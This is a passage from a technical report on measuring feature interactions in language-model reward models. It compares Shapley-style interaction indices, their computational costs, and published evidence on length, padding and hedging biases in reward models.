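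These examples suggest using Shapley-Taylor when a developer wants a single feature's credit to mean its effect on the baseline, and Faith-Shap when they want to predict the model's output for many combinations of features. If groups of three were allowed, the two measures would agree about the judge, because both would give the full point to the group of three and nothing to anything smaller.

Efficiency alone does not determine how much credit the cross-response pairs get. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that Shapley-Taylor remains efficient even if some feature orders are more likely than others. In each order, the judge's point goes to the last two of the three features. The pair within A therefore gets the whole point if B's figure always comes first, while the cross-response pairs get it all if B's figure always comes last. Symmetry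 rules out such choices by requiring the explainer to treat A's and B's features alike, which makes the cross-response share 2/3.

### Tests for a pair of responses

The signs in an explanation of a preference should reverse when the two responses swap places. Linearity and symmetry guarantee this if the preference function is antisymmetric and each response keeps its own baseline. The four averages and Integrated Hessians therefore meet this requirement. Archipelago's group credits do too, but its detection scores don't, because squaring removes the sign. These scores can show that A's source interacts with B's figure, but not which response benefits.

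Adding the same constant to every score should not change the explanation. All of the measures meet this requirement, even when they explain a single score, because they use only differences between values of v. If the explainer also masks words in the prompt, the constant c(x) can add interactions between those words to the explanation of each score, but not to that of the margin.

A separable model's margin has no cross-response interactions, as shown earlier, and the four averages, Archipelago's detection scores and Integrated Hessians all give zero for them. But for an unsmoothed ReLU network, a zero from Integrated Hessians isn't evidence that the model is separable, because the method gives zero for every interaction. Archipelago's group credit doesn't test separability either. In the model r = 2·correct + long, the group of A's correctness and B's length gets 2 − 1 = 1, although the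 two don't interact.

Interactions within a response should also be the same whether the explainer uses the margin or the response's own score, except that the sign is reversed for B. All four averages meet this requirement, because the other response's features don't affect these interactions and adding irrelevant features doesn't change how a measure draws p.

The opposite test, whether a measure finds cross-response interactions that exist, is harder to pass. Take the judge who prefers correct answers and uses length only to break ties. This time both answers are correct and long, and the baseline for each is a wrong, short answer. The preference function is the judge's decision, +1, 0 or −1. The interaction between A's correctness and B's length depends on the context:

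| Other features present | Effect of B's length if A is wrong | Effect of B's length if A is correct | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| A is long | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B is correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A is long and B is correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Making A correct stops B's length from mattering if B is wrong, but if B is correct it creates a tie, and B's length starts to matter. A's correctness and B's length therefore interact in every context, but the interactions cancel, so the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap all give 0. Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 because it puts more weight on small contexts, though the interactions in other functions can cancel under its weights too. Archipelago's detection score is 1 because it squares the interactions, which prevents them from canceling. Integrated Hessians doesn't apply, because a decision has no useful derivatives.

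A nonzero average is therefore evidence of an interaction, but the average can also be zero because interactions of opposite sign cancel. To check whether a model is separable, a developer should measure the interaction in several individual contexts and keep the signs. Archipelago's two contexts are a good start. In this example, the interaction would be +1 with everything else absent and −1 with everything else present, which is more informative than any of the averages.

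### What these measures have found in language models

No published study appears to have applied these measures to interactions between two responses in a trained Bradley-Terry reward model. The closest precedent for two texts may be a test by Dhamdhere and colleagues on a model that reads a passage and a question together and answers the question. They used Shapley-Taylor to find interactions between the two texts, where the model matched words of the passage with words of the question, such as "percent" with "percentage".

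Within a single text, the measures often find sensible combinations of words. Tsai and colleagues explained a model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. "Never" and "forgot" each had negative credit, but their interaction in "I have Never forgot this movie" was +0.818. Janizek and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a language model, while a simpler network that misclassified the sentence showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". They also found that several negative adjectives describing the same noun interacted positively, because each additional adjective mattered less.

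A method can look better than it is on individual examples, so a test with known answers is more convincing. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained models to perfection on artificial languages whose grammars they had written themselves. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only in certain configurations.

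*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley-Taylor to GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens, to look for general patterns. Tokens interacted more when they were close together and when they belonged to the same fixed expression, especially an idiom such as "close call", whose meaning doesn't follow from its words. The effect was smaller for expressions like "near miss", which are common but can be understood literally, so frequent co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the interactions.

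The evidence about grammar is weaker. The researchers measured how far apart two tokens were in a sentence's grammatical structure and compared pairs separated by the same number of words. In GPT-2, grammatically closer tokens interacted more, but the correlations were only −0.05 to −0.09. In BERT they ranged from −0.09 to 0.04. An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite, that BERT relied on grammar more than GPT-2 did. That version cut sentences off after 50 tokens instead of 20, and the two versions also describe different ways of estimating the index. It isn't clear which change reversed the result, but a finding that depends on such choices is weak evidence about the models.

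Their version of the index would also need changes for use on preferences. GPT-2 and BERT output many numbers, so the researchers divide the overall size of the interaction by the size of the full output. The result has no sign, so it can't reverse when two responses swap places. For a single score, the division also makes the result depend on an arbitrary constant. In the earlier table, where the correct, long answer scores 4 and the interaction is 1, the result would be 0.25, but adding 4 points to every score would reduce it to 0.125. Dividing by the margin instead would remove this dependence but inflate the interaction when the margin is small. An interaction of 0.1 would count as 0.025 when the margin is 4, but 10 when the margin is 0.01.

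Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, avoid averaging. They explain the log-odds a language model gives to a legal judgment, using 10 phrases from each case. Their formula adds an amount for each AND pattern whose phrases are all present and for each OR pattern with at least one phrase present. With enough patterns, it reproduces the model's output for all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked phrases. They look for the version whose patterns have the smallest total strength, and drop patterns that contribute almost nothing.

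In one case, Andy bit a man and caused a slight injury, and Bob then killed the man with a shovel. A legal model correctly chose "Assault" for Andy, but Bob's actions strongly affected its output. The phrase "with a shovel" added 0.93, and "death" subtracted 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total strength came from patterns that fit the annotations of legal experts and volunteers. Chen and colleagues report that over half of the interactions across four models were unreasonable or wrong as grounds for the judgment. A reward model could also prefer the better response for bad reasons, and an accuracy score wouldn't reveal it.

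Chen and colleagues call every pattern an interaction, even one with a single phrase. Both of Bob's phrases above are single-phrase effects, which ordinary attribution might also have revealed. They also report that positive and negative effects cancel out roughly 60% of the total strength, and interpret this as a sign of unreliable noise. But the formula itself can produce cancellation. For example, a rule might give a score of 1 to any answer with at least two of three good qualities, and 0 to any other. With AND patterns alone, each pair gets +1 and the group of three gets −2, so 80% of the strength cancels by their measure, even though no quality lowers the score. Allowing OR patterns may reduce this effect, but we can't treat the 60% as a measure of noise without knowing how much cancellation a sensible rule would produce.

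Explanations that include interactions can also predict a model's outputs better. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that they reproduced language models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than credits for single features did. It also found interactions between attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This suggests a way to study interactions between a reward model's internal features without choosing attributes in advance. An earlier method, *SPEX* (Kang and colleagues, 2025), found interactions that matched human annotations on questions that require combining several facts.

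### What the axioms leave open

The axioms don't determine the baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of measure. In the example with the sourced figure, the cross-response pairs got between 4/9 and 1 because the baseline for B had no figure. If the explainer instead removes features only from A, B's figure is always present, so it can't receive credit. The interaction between A's figure and A's source then becomes 1 under all four averages, and every cross-response interaction disappears.

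Researchers choose baselines in different ways. Janizek and colleagues average over several baselines from the training data because choosing a single one can be difficult. Chen and colleagues learn a replacement for each phrase. Neither approach follows from the axioms, so two explainers who agree on Faith-Shap could still report different interactions for the same pair of responses.

The axioms also don't establish that an explanation helps anyone. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it intuitive that three-way effects should not count toward the credit for single features, while Tsai and colleagues think the axiom that guarantees this is unnatural. Each side supports its view with small games in which the other side's measure gives a strange answer. Such games clarify what a number means, but they can't show which number a developer would use correctly.

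Faithfulness of fit is the closest to a practical standard because it measures how well the credits predict what the model does. But Faith-Shap fits its credits to texts with features removed, while developers usually want to know about a fluent rewrite. A direct test would give developers the credits for a pair of responses, ask them to predict how a particular edit will change the margin, and then score the edited pair to check their predictions. A measure with a worse fit could do better on this test if Faith-Shap's negative credits mislead people.

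## What the computation costs

Suppose response A has 300 tokens and response B has 400. There are 300 × 400 = 120,000 pairs with one token from each response, and another 124,650 pairs within the two responses. Each of the 700 tokens can be present or masked, so there are 2⁷⁰⁰ maskings, a number with 211 digits. Computing an exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index requires the model's output for every masking.

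Even a single context per pair of tokens requires many runs of a joint reward model. If the context is empty, the explainer needs one run with every token masked, 700 with one token present, and 120,000 with one token from each response present, for a total of 120,701. Archipelago's two contexts would take twice as many.

### What separate scoring saves

A separable model scores each response on its own, so scoring a thousand masked versions of A and a thousand of B takes 2,000 forward passes, each a single run on one text. Subtracting each of B's scores from each of A's gives a million margins. A network that reads both responses together needs a million passes to compute the same margins, or two million if the explainer averages both orders. At 50 passes per second, the separable model takes 40 seconds and the joint network takes about five and a half hours for one order.

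The table is unnecessary for the margin, because it adds no information to the 2,000 scores and all its cross-response interactions are zero. It is useful for interactions on the probability scale and for the general preference model.

Separability can make exact calculation possible for sentences, but not for tokens, since B alone has 2⁴⁰⁰ token maskings. If A has 15 sentences and B has 20, a joint model needs 2³⁵ runs, about 34 billion, while a separable one needs 2¹⁵ + 2²⁰, about 1.1 million. At 50 runs per second, the joint model would take 22 years and the separable one 6 hours.

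Baniecki and colleagues measured the speedup on SigLIP-2, a similarity model with separate encoders for images and captions. Comparing every masked caption with every masked image made the model's computation over 20 times faster, but the whole explanation only about 5 times faster, because choosing the maskings and fitting the credits also take time. Reused maskings also provide less information than fresh ones. The researchers prove bounds on how precisely the resulting grid of values estimates an explanation's average squared error. With 1,000 maskings on each side, the grid's million values give an estimate as precise as between 500 and a million independent values would.

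These counts assume that one forward pass gives a score. Generative reward models generate a judgment before the score, which takes a forward pass for each token. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model by averaging the scores from several judgments of each response. Averaging eight judgments per masking would require 16,000 judgments for the 2,000 maskings above.

### Working with fewer features

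Grouping tokens into sentences reduces the 120,000 cross-response pairs in the example to 300, but the explainer can no longer detect interactions between words in the same sentence, such as "not" and "good". Grouping by attribute can reduce the number further, but each combination of attributes requires a rewritten text.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a substitute model once, on 20,000 queries to the original model, and then explains new prompts without querying the original again. LIME uses 1,000 queries to explain each of the paper's prompts, which average about 15 sentences, so the substitute takes fewer queries overall when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. A developer with thousands of preferences to explain could do the same for a reward model. But the substitute may be wrong about unfamiliar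 responses, and the developer would have to run the reward model again to find out.

Another option is to look for interactions only among the most important features. Baniecki and colleagues worked with a CLIP model whose 196 image patches and 30 caption tokens form 25,425 pairs. Keeping only the 72 features with the largest individual credits leaves 2,556 pairs. This can discard features with important interactions, because a feature that helps in some contexts and hurts in others may get little individual credit.

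### Sampling and regression

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) run every masking only when there are at most 25 features, which takes up to 34 million runs. With more features, an explainer usually has to estimate the interactions from a sample of maskings.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) compares several estimators, including permutation sampling, which adds features in a random order and measures interactions only between neighbors in that order. For 700 tokens, one order takes about 1,400 runs and covers 699 of the 244,650 pairs. Covering each pair once, on average, therefore takes about 490,000 runs, and one measurement per pair gives a very noisy estimate.

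SHAP-IQ uses each run to update the estimate for every pair, multiplying the output by a weight that depends on which members of the pair are present. The variance of these estimates grows with the square of the outputs' size, which is a problem for reward models because their scores contain an arbitrary constant. If a model's scores are all near −30, the constant cancels from the exact interactions but not from estimates based on a finite sample, so it adds noise. Subtracting the score of the fully masked response first avoids most of this added noise. SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by grouping maskings by size and by which members of the pair are present, then averaging each group separately.

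KernelSHAP-IQ treats the problem as a regression. It looks for credits that best predict the outputs, using the formula

predicted output = sum of the Shapley values of the features present − ½ × sum of the interactions of pairs with only one member present.

In the earlier table, correctness had a Shapley value of 2.5, length had 1.5, and their interaction was 1. The formula correctly predicts the scores of a correct, short answer (2.5 − 0.5 = 2) and a wrong, long one (1.5 − 0.5 = 1). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the best-fitting pair terms are the Shapley interactions if the regression gives each masking the right weight. For groups larger than pairs, they support the corresponding claim with experiments.

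A regression generally needs at least as many runs as it has unknown credits. For the 35 sentences, there are 630 unknowns (35 single credits and 595 pair credits), so a few thousand runs may be enough. For the 700 tokens, there are 245,350 unknowns, which makes both the runs and the fitting impractical. If the reward model is separable, the explainer can fit each response separately, with 120 unknowns for A's sentences and 210 for B's.

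The software library *shapiq* (2024) includes many of these estimators and 100 benchmark problems for comparing them. The best estimator depended on the application, so a developer should test several on responses short enough for an exact calculation. A developer can also test them on a separable reward model, whose margin has no cross-response interactions. If an estimator treats all the features of both responses together, any nonzero value it gives for a cross-response pair in that model is entirely error.

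### Searching for a few large interactions

SPEX avoids estimating every pair by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Kang and colleagues describe the model's output with Fourier coefficients, one for each set of features. A set's coefficient is the average output over all maskings, after flipping the sign of each output whose masking keeps an odd number of the set's features. For correctness and length in the table, this gives (4 − 2 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. A pair's coefficient is always a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction.

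The method finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. It links each token at random to some of eight on-off switches. A token is present when an odd number of its switches are on, so the 256 settings of the switches produce 256 maskings.
2. It runs the model on these maskings and converts the outputs into 256 totals. Each total is the sum of many coefficients, but if few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
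3. It repeats the runs with selected tokens flipped between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign when the flip affects an odd number of its features, so the sequence of signs acts as a barcode for the set.
4. It decodes the barcodes and subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other totals that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its total, so the decoding continues until it finds no more.

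The flips follow a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. Small coefficients in the same total can make some of the signs wrong, but the code makes it possible to identify the set of features anyway. With the researchers' settings, the basic decoder works if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can identify an interaction among three tokens despite two wrong signs.

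SPEX uses three independent sets of links. For 700 tokens, it uses 51 versions of each masking, including the unflipped one, so it needs 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs, fewer than one for every six pairs of tokens. The number grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so analyzing A and B separately saves little. It takes 70,656 passes, compared with 78,336 for scoring both responses under each of the 39,168 maskings. Separate analysis also rules out false cross-response interactions.

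Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness with R², the share of the variation in a model's outputs on new random maskings that the explanation predicts. They tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. LIME has no interaction terms, while the regression in the last column includes all pairwise interactions.

| Dataset | Features | SPEX | LIME | Regression on all pairs |
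|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Movie reviews | 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 | Not feasible |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Not feasible |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | Not feasible |

Interactions improved the predictions throughout, but the ordinary regression did about as well as SPEX where it was feasible. A developer has little reason to use anything more elaborate for the 35 sentences in the example. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX left just over half of the variation unexplained. The test maskings hide about half of the text on average, so a high R² doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for a response with one sentence changed.

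The assumption that few interactions matter has some support from language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a model's outputs on every masked version of an input. Because this check requires every masking, it is possible only with few features. With 10 features, 3% is about 31 interactions, but with 700 it would be an astronomical number. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that most interactions are close to zero. Neither result is about reward models, whose scores for a long answer might depend on many small effects. A developer can test whether a few interactions are enough by measuring R² on maskings that SPEX didn't use.

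### Letting decision trees find the interactions

*ProxySPEX* adds a second assumption, that sets of features that interact strongly usually contain smaller sets that do too. For example, if three words interact strongly, some pairs of those words probably do as well. In tests on movie reviews and captioned images, when one feature was removed from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient over 80% of the time.

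The method runs the model on random maskings and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough in the tests. A final regression adjusts their values if this improves predictions on held-out maskings.

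*ProxySPEX* reports that its method matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. Because fitting the trees also takes time, the total speedup was about 3 times for a small language model and 5 times for CLIP. The experiments used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs for n features, on inputs with up to 512 features. For 700 tokens, that formula gives 13,000 to 53,000 runs. The upper end is more than SPEX's standard 39,168, so whether ProxySPEX needs fewer runs depends on whether the smaller samples give good results.

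The trees did poorly in a simulation where a few groups of five features mattered but their smaller subsets didn't. Joint reward models could have interactions like this. Suppose a judge adds a point to A's score when both responses use lists or neither does. If each response uses a list half the time, neither response's list changes the score on average. Tree-fitting algorithms usually choose one feature at a time by how much it improves the prediction, so they might never try the two features together.

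Thies and colleagues' 2026 successor, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but gets the interactions out of them faster. ProxySPEX's calculation can take four times as long for each extra level of a tree, while ProxySHAP needs only one pass over the tree's end points for each interaction. It can also correct for the trees' mistakes, using the fact that interactions are linear:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors.

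The trees give the first term exactly, and the method estimates the second from the same runs. The correction can make the estimate worse, because it adds noise that grows with the number of features and the size of the interacting groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, it needs a large sample, which was over 10,000 runs in their experiments.

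Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. In many tests on tabular data, the model being explained was tree-based, which favors ProxySHAP, but it kept its advantage on language models and other networks. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 features and 1,000 to 100,000 runs, it explained similarity better than Baniecki and colleagues' regression did. The correction made it about 10 times slower there without improving the result.

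Trees can give the wrong answer about whether a model compares features across the pair. A tree trained on a separable model's margins may split on a token of A and then, in only one of the two branches, on a token of B. The tree then has a cross-response interaction that the model doesn't have. Trees can also miss a real interaction, because two tokens get an interaction of zero whenever no path through a tree uses both. Training separate trees on each response's scores prevents the first error.

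### Derivatives and rewrites

The number of passes a gradient method needs depends mainly on the number of steps along the path. For a separable model, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 100 gradient calculations, 50 for each response, to assign credit to all 700 tokens in the two responses. More tokens make each calculation slower but don't increase the number of calculations.

Interactions take more computation. The integrated Jacobians described earlier need one gradient per step for each number in a response's encoding. If a general preference model encodes each response as six numbers, 50 steps take 600 gradient calculations across the two responses, which is enough to assign credit to all 120,000 cross-response pairs. Layers near the input may need far more steps. A joint network needs second derivatives at each of the 2,500 points on a 50-by-50 grid. One calculation can cover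 a token of A paired with every token of B, so A's 300 tokens require 750,000 calculations, nearly as many as the million passes for the table of maskings.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives to attribute a language model's output to its input tokens. Processing 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens each took 1,230 seconds. Splitting each input into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds but lowered the paper's measure of attribution quality from 0.58 to 0.54. Adding a simplified approximation of the second derivatives reduced the time to 580 seconds. Windows would be a poor choice for a joint reward model, because the method couldn't measure interactions between a token of A and a token of B that never share a window.

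The computation needed for counterfactual rewrites grows with the number of attributes and responses. Applying RATE to 15 attributes in 1,000 pairs of responses takes 60,000 rewrites, two for each attribute of each response. A language model must generate each rewrite token by token, while scoring it takes a single pass. Testing every pair of attributes within one response would add 105 rewrites with two changes each. But testing one specific interaction, such as whether A's correctness interacts with B's length, can take only two rewrites and four comparisons.

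The table shows how much computation the example pair requires, where the responses have 300 and 400 tokens, or 15 and 20 sentences. Where the model type is "any", a run means one comparison, which takes two passes if the model is separable.

| Method | Model type | Calls needed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, by sentence | Separable | 1.1 million passes | Misses interactions between words in a sentence |
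| Exact, by sentence | Joint | 34 billion runs | Takes years |
| 1,000 × 1,000 maskings | Separate encoders | 2,000 passes | The million values are not independent |
| 1,000 × 1,000 maskings | Joint | 1 million runs | One order of the responses may give different results from the other |
| Permutation sampling, by token | Any | 490,000 runs to cover each pair once | Estimates are very noisy |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, by sentence | Any | More than 630 runs | Sampling error can look like an interaction |
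| SPEX, by token | Any | 39,168 runs | Decoding fails if many interactions matter |
| ProxySPEX, by token | Any | 13,000 to 53,000 runs | Trees miss features that matter only in combination |
| ProxySHAP, by token | Any | No fixed number; 1,000 to 100,000 runs in the CLIP test | Trees can create false cross-response interactions |
| Integrated Jacobians, by token | Separate encoders | 600 gradients | Too few steps or a poor reference text distorts the credits |
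| Second derivatives, by token | Joint | 750,000 calculations | A coarse grid gives inaccurate credits |
| Rewrites, one attribute per response | Any | 2 rewrites and 4 runs | The rewriter changes something else |

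## What has been found about length and other spurious drivers

No published study appears to have computed cross-response interactions for a trained language reward model. The closest method, Pref-SHAP by Hu, Chau and colleagues, attributes preferences only to single features. For separable reward models, cross-response interactions are always zero on the margin between the two rewards.

Most evidence about spurious drivers comes from correlations and from experiments that edit responses. For length, these two kinds of evidence can even show effects in opposite directions.

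### Length in correlations and in edited answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same language model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, raising its average length to 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

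The table shows how often each reward model did so, and the rank correlation between length and score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Reward model | Correlation of length and score | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Verbose wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
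| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

All five correlations are positive, but only the DeBERTa model preferred the correct solution more often when it was lengthened. The four newer models preferred it 8 to 25 percentage points less often. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers.

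The disagreement may come partly from the subject matter, since RewardBench 2 also covers chat and safety, and may come partly from pooling responses to different prompts. If prompts that call for long answers have a high constant c(x), length and score will be correlated even if the model never scores the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each prompt on another benchmark, the correlations within prompts averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

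The same problem can make a length correction look successful when it isn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* reexamined a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. The average magnitude of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

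The last column of the table shows a correction that Fein and colleagues make inside the model. They average the difference in final-layer activations between verbose and concise solutions, scale it to length 1, and call the result p. They then replace a response's activations h with

h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights w, this lowers it by (w·p)(p·h). The amount depends on one response only, so the corrected model is still separable. The correction closed most of the gap between concise and verbose solutions for every model except the Llama-based Skywork model, where the gap only shrank from 7.5 to 5.5 points.

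The experiment can't show whether length and correctness interact, because the researchers never lengthened the incorrect solutions. A reward model might penalize verbosity equally in correct and incorrect solutions, or only in correct ones. The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes into the longer solutions, and a good reward model should penalize those mistakes.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, edited the length and content of responses separately. For each pair of responses, they had GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same meaning but a different length, by adding or deleting filler and repetition. They also had it write versions of similar length but different content, for example by removing details or substituting false information. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons with a length-edited version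 reverse the reward model's preference.

By this test, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were length-biased for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so this isn't an estimate for preference data in general. The figure also depends on the edits preserving meaning. The researchers checked this with a classifier, which rejected fewer than 1% of the edits, so either nearly all of them preserved meaning or the classifier was lenient.

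The researchers then retrained reward models on the edited responses. If the model preferred a long response A to B but reversed its preference once A was shortened to B's length, they trained it to prefer B to the shortened A. The original label favored A, and the only evidence that B is better is the reward model's own score. If annotators had a good reason for choosing A that the score doesn't reflect, the new label is wrong.

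On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, retraining raised one model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model no longer favored long responses but still could not identify the better one. Its average on the first RewardBench was also close to chance, at 50.6%. A policy trained with it still won 32.6% of comparisons with a reference model, up from 28.5% for one trained with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter on average.

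Length is also related to which comparisons a reward model has to memorize. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, so that 20 models trained on any given comparison and 5 did not. When the chosen response was longer or more complex, the models usually predicted the choice even if they hadn't trained on that comparison. When the chosen response was simpler, their predictions depended much more on having trained on it. In one dataset, the comparisons where the two groups of models differed most included some whose chosen response was a single word.

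### Why "longer than the rival" need not be an interaction

A reward model that usually picks the longer response seems to be comparing lengths, which sounds like an interaction across the pair. But suppose each word adds 0.01 points, so that r = 0.01L + q, where L is the number of words and q is everything else. The margin is then

r(A) − r(B) = 0.01(L_A − L_B) + q_A − q_B.

The difference in length appears exactly in the margin, although the model never compared the two responses. Adding 100 words to A raises the margin by 1 point whether B has 50 words or 500, so the interaction between the two lengths is zero.

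The effect of length can be nonlinear. If the score rises with the logarithm of length, the margin depends on the ratio L_A/L_B, and doubling A's length has the same effect against every rival. With any other function of length, a given change to A's length also has the same effect against every rival, as long as the model applies the function to each response separately.

An explainer can still create a false interaction by cutting A to B's length. Under the linear rule, suppose A has 300 words and B has either 100 or 200 words of equal quality. A's margin is 2 against the 100-word B and 1 against the 200-word B. Cutting A to B's length reduces the margin to 0 in both cases, so the effect of A's extra length seems to depend on B, but only because the explainer cut 200 words in one case and 100 in the other. Kim and colleagues match lengths this way, which is reasonable for testing whether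 a preference holds at equal length but would be the wrong baseline for measuring interactions.

A preference about relative length can still involve a real interaction. A judge might prefer the longer of two answers unless it is more than twice as long, in which case the shorter one wins. A 180-word answer then beats a 100-word one, and a 320-word answer beats the 180-word one, but the 100-word answer beats the 320-word one, forming a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

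The four-comparison test from earlier would detect it. Count a win for A as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0:

| | B has 100 words | B has 180 words |
|---|---|---|
| A has 180 words | +1 | 0 |
| A has 320 words | −1 | +1 |

Lengthening A turns its win against the short rival into a loss and its tie with the longer rival into a win. The interaction is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 1 = 3. This is a crossover interaction, so only a joint model can produce it, and detecting it requires varying the lengths of both responses.

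### Padding and information

Language models that judge two answers side by side are joint models and also tend to favor longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) divide the drivers of an answer's win rate into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They argue that length affects a judge's choice through information mass.

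The 2024 preprint of the same paper compares GPT-4's judgments with people's for several styles of answer. The standard test uses the same reference answers for every style, while AdapAlpaca, the paper's alternative, uses reference answers similar in length to the ones being tested. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each style won. The "length-adjusted" column uses a common statistical correction to estimate each style's win rate with GPT-4 as judge and the effect of length removed.

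| Style | People, standard | GPT-4, standard | GPT-4, length-adjusted | People, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People also strongly preferred the detailed answers to the concise ones, so GPT-4's preference for them can't all be bias. The statistical correction gave the concise answers 35.2%, more than people did even at matched lengths. It gave the quality-enhanced answers 49.4%, well below the 58.9% people gave them. The correction probably removed some of the value of the information along with the effect of length.

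These results can't show whether an answer's length interacts with the length of the answer it is compared with, because the matched test only compares concise answers with short references and detailed answers with long ones. The full design would also compare concise answers with long references and detailed answers with short ones.

The distinction between padding and information also affects how to interpret the experiments on reward models. Fein and colleagues' rewriter added explanations and context, while Kim and colleagues' edits mostly added or removed filler. A reward model could reward one kind of length and penalize the other, so the two studies may be measuring different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people often share reward models' preference for lists, which similarly suggests that not every surface feature should be treated as spurious.

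An interaction analysis could separate the two kinds of length. Someone could write four versions of an answer: the original, one with 60 words of padding, one with 60 words of relevant new facts, and one with both. Suppose that a reward model gives them these scores:

| | No padding | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| New facts | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Padding raises the score of the thin answer by 0.5 and lowers that of the informative one by 0.3, an interaction of −0.8. The Shapley value of padding in the last version is only 0.1, the average of 0.5 and −0.3. A policy with no more facts to add could still gain half a point by padding, but a developer who saw only the Shapley value might conclude that padding hardly matters.

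When a judge takes both answers as input, information can also interact across the pair. A fact that A has and B lacks isn't enough to create an interaction, for the same reason that greater length isn't. If the fact is worth 1 point wherever it appears, it cancels when both answers have it. But if A gives a wrong date and the judge can't detect the error from A alone, A loses no points unless B gives the correct date, which reveals the conflict. The penalty for A's mistake then depends on B's content, which a separable model can't represent.

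### Hedging, agreement and other drivers

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models penalize uncertainty, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the five models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both responses gave the same wrong answer, the models usually preferred the confident one. On math questions, they preferred the hedged one in 0.7% to 26.7% of cases. On a dataset of factual questions, however, one model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

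Here a good reward model should have an interaction within the response. Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one, so the interaction between correctness and hedging,

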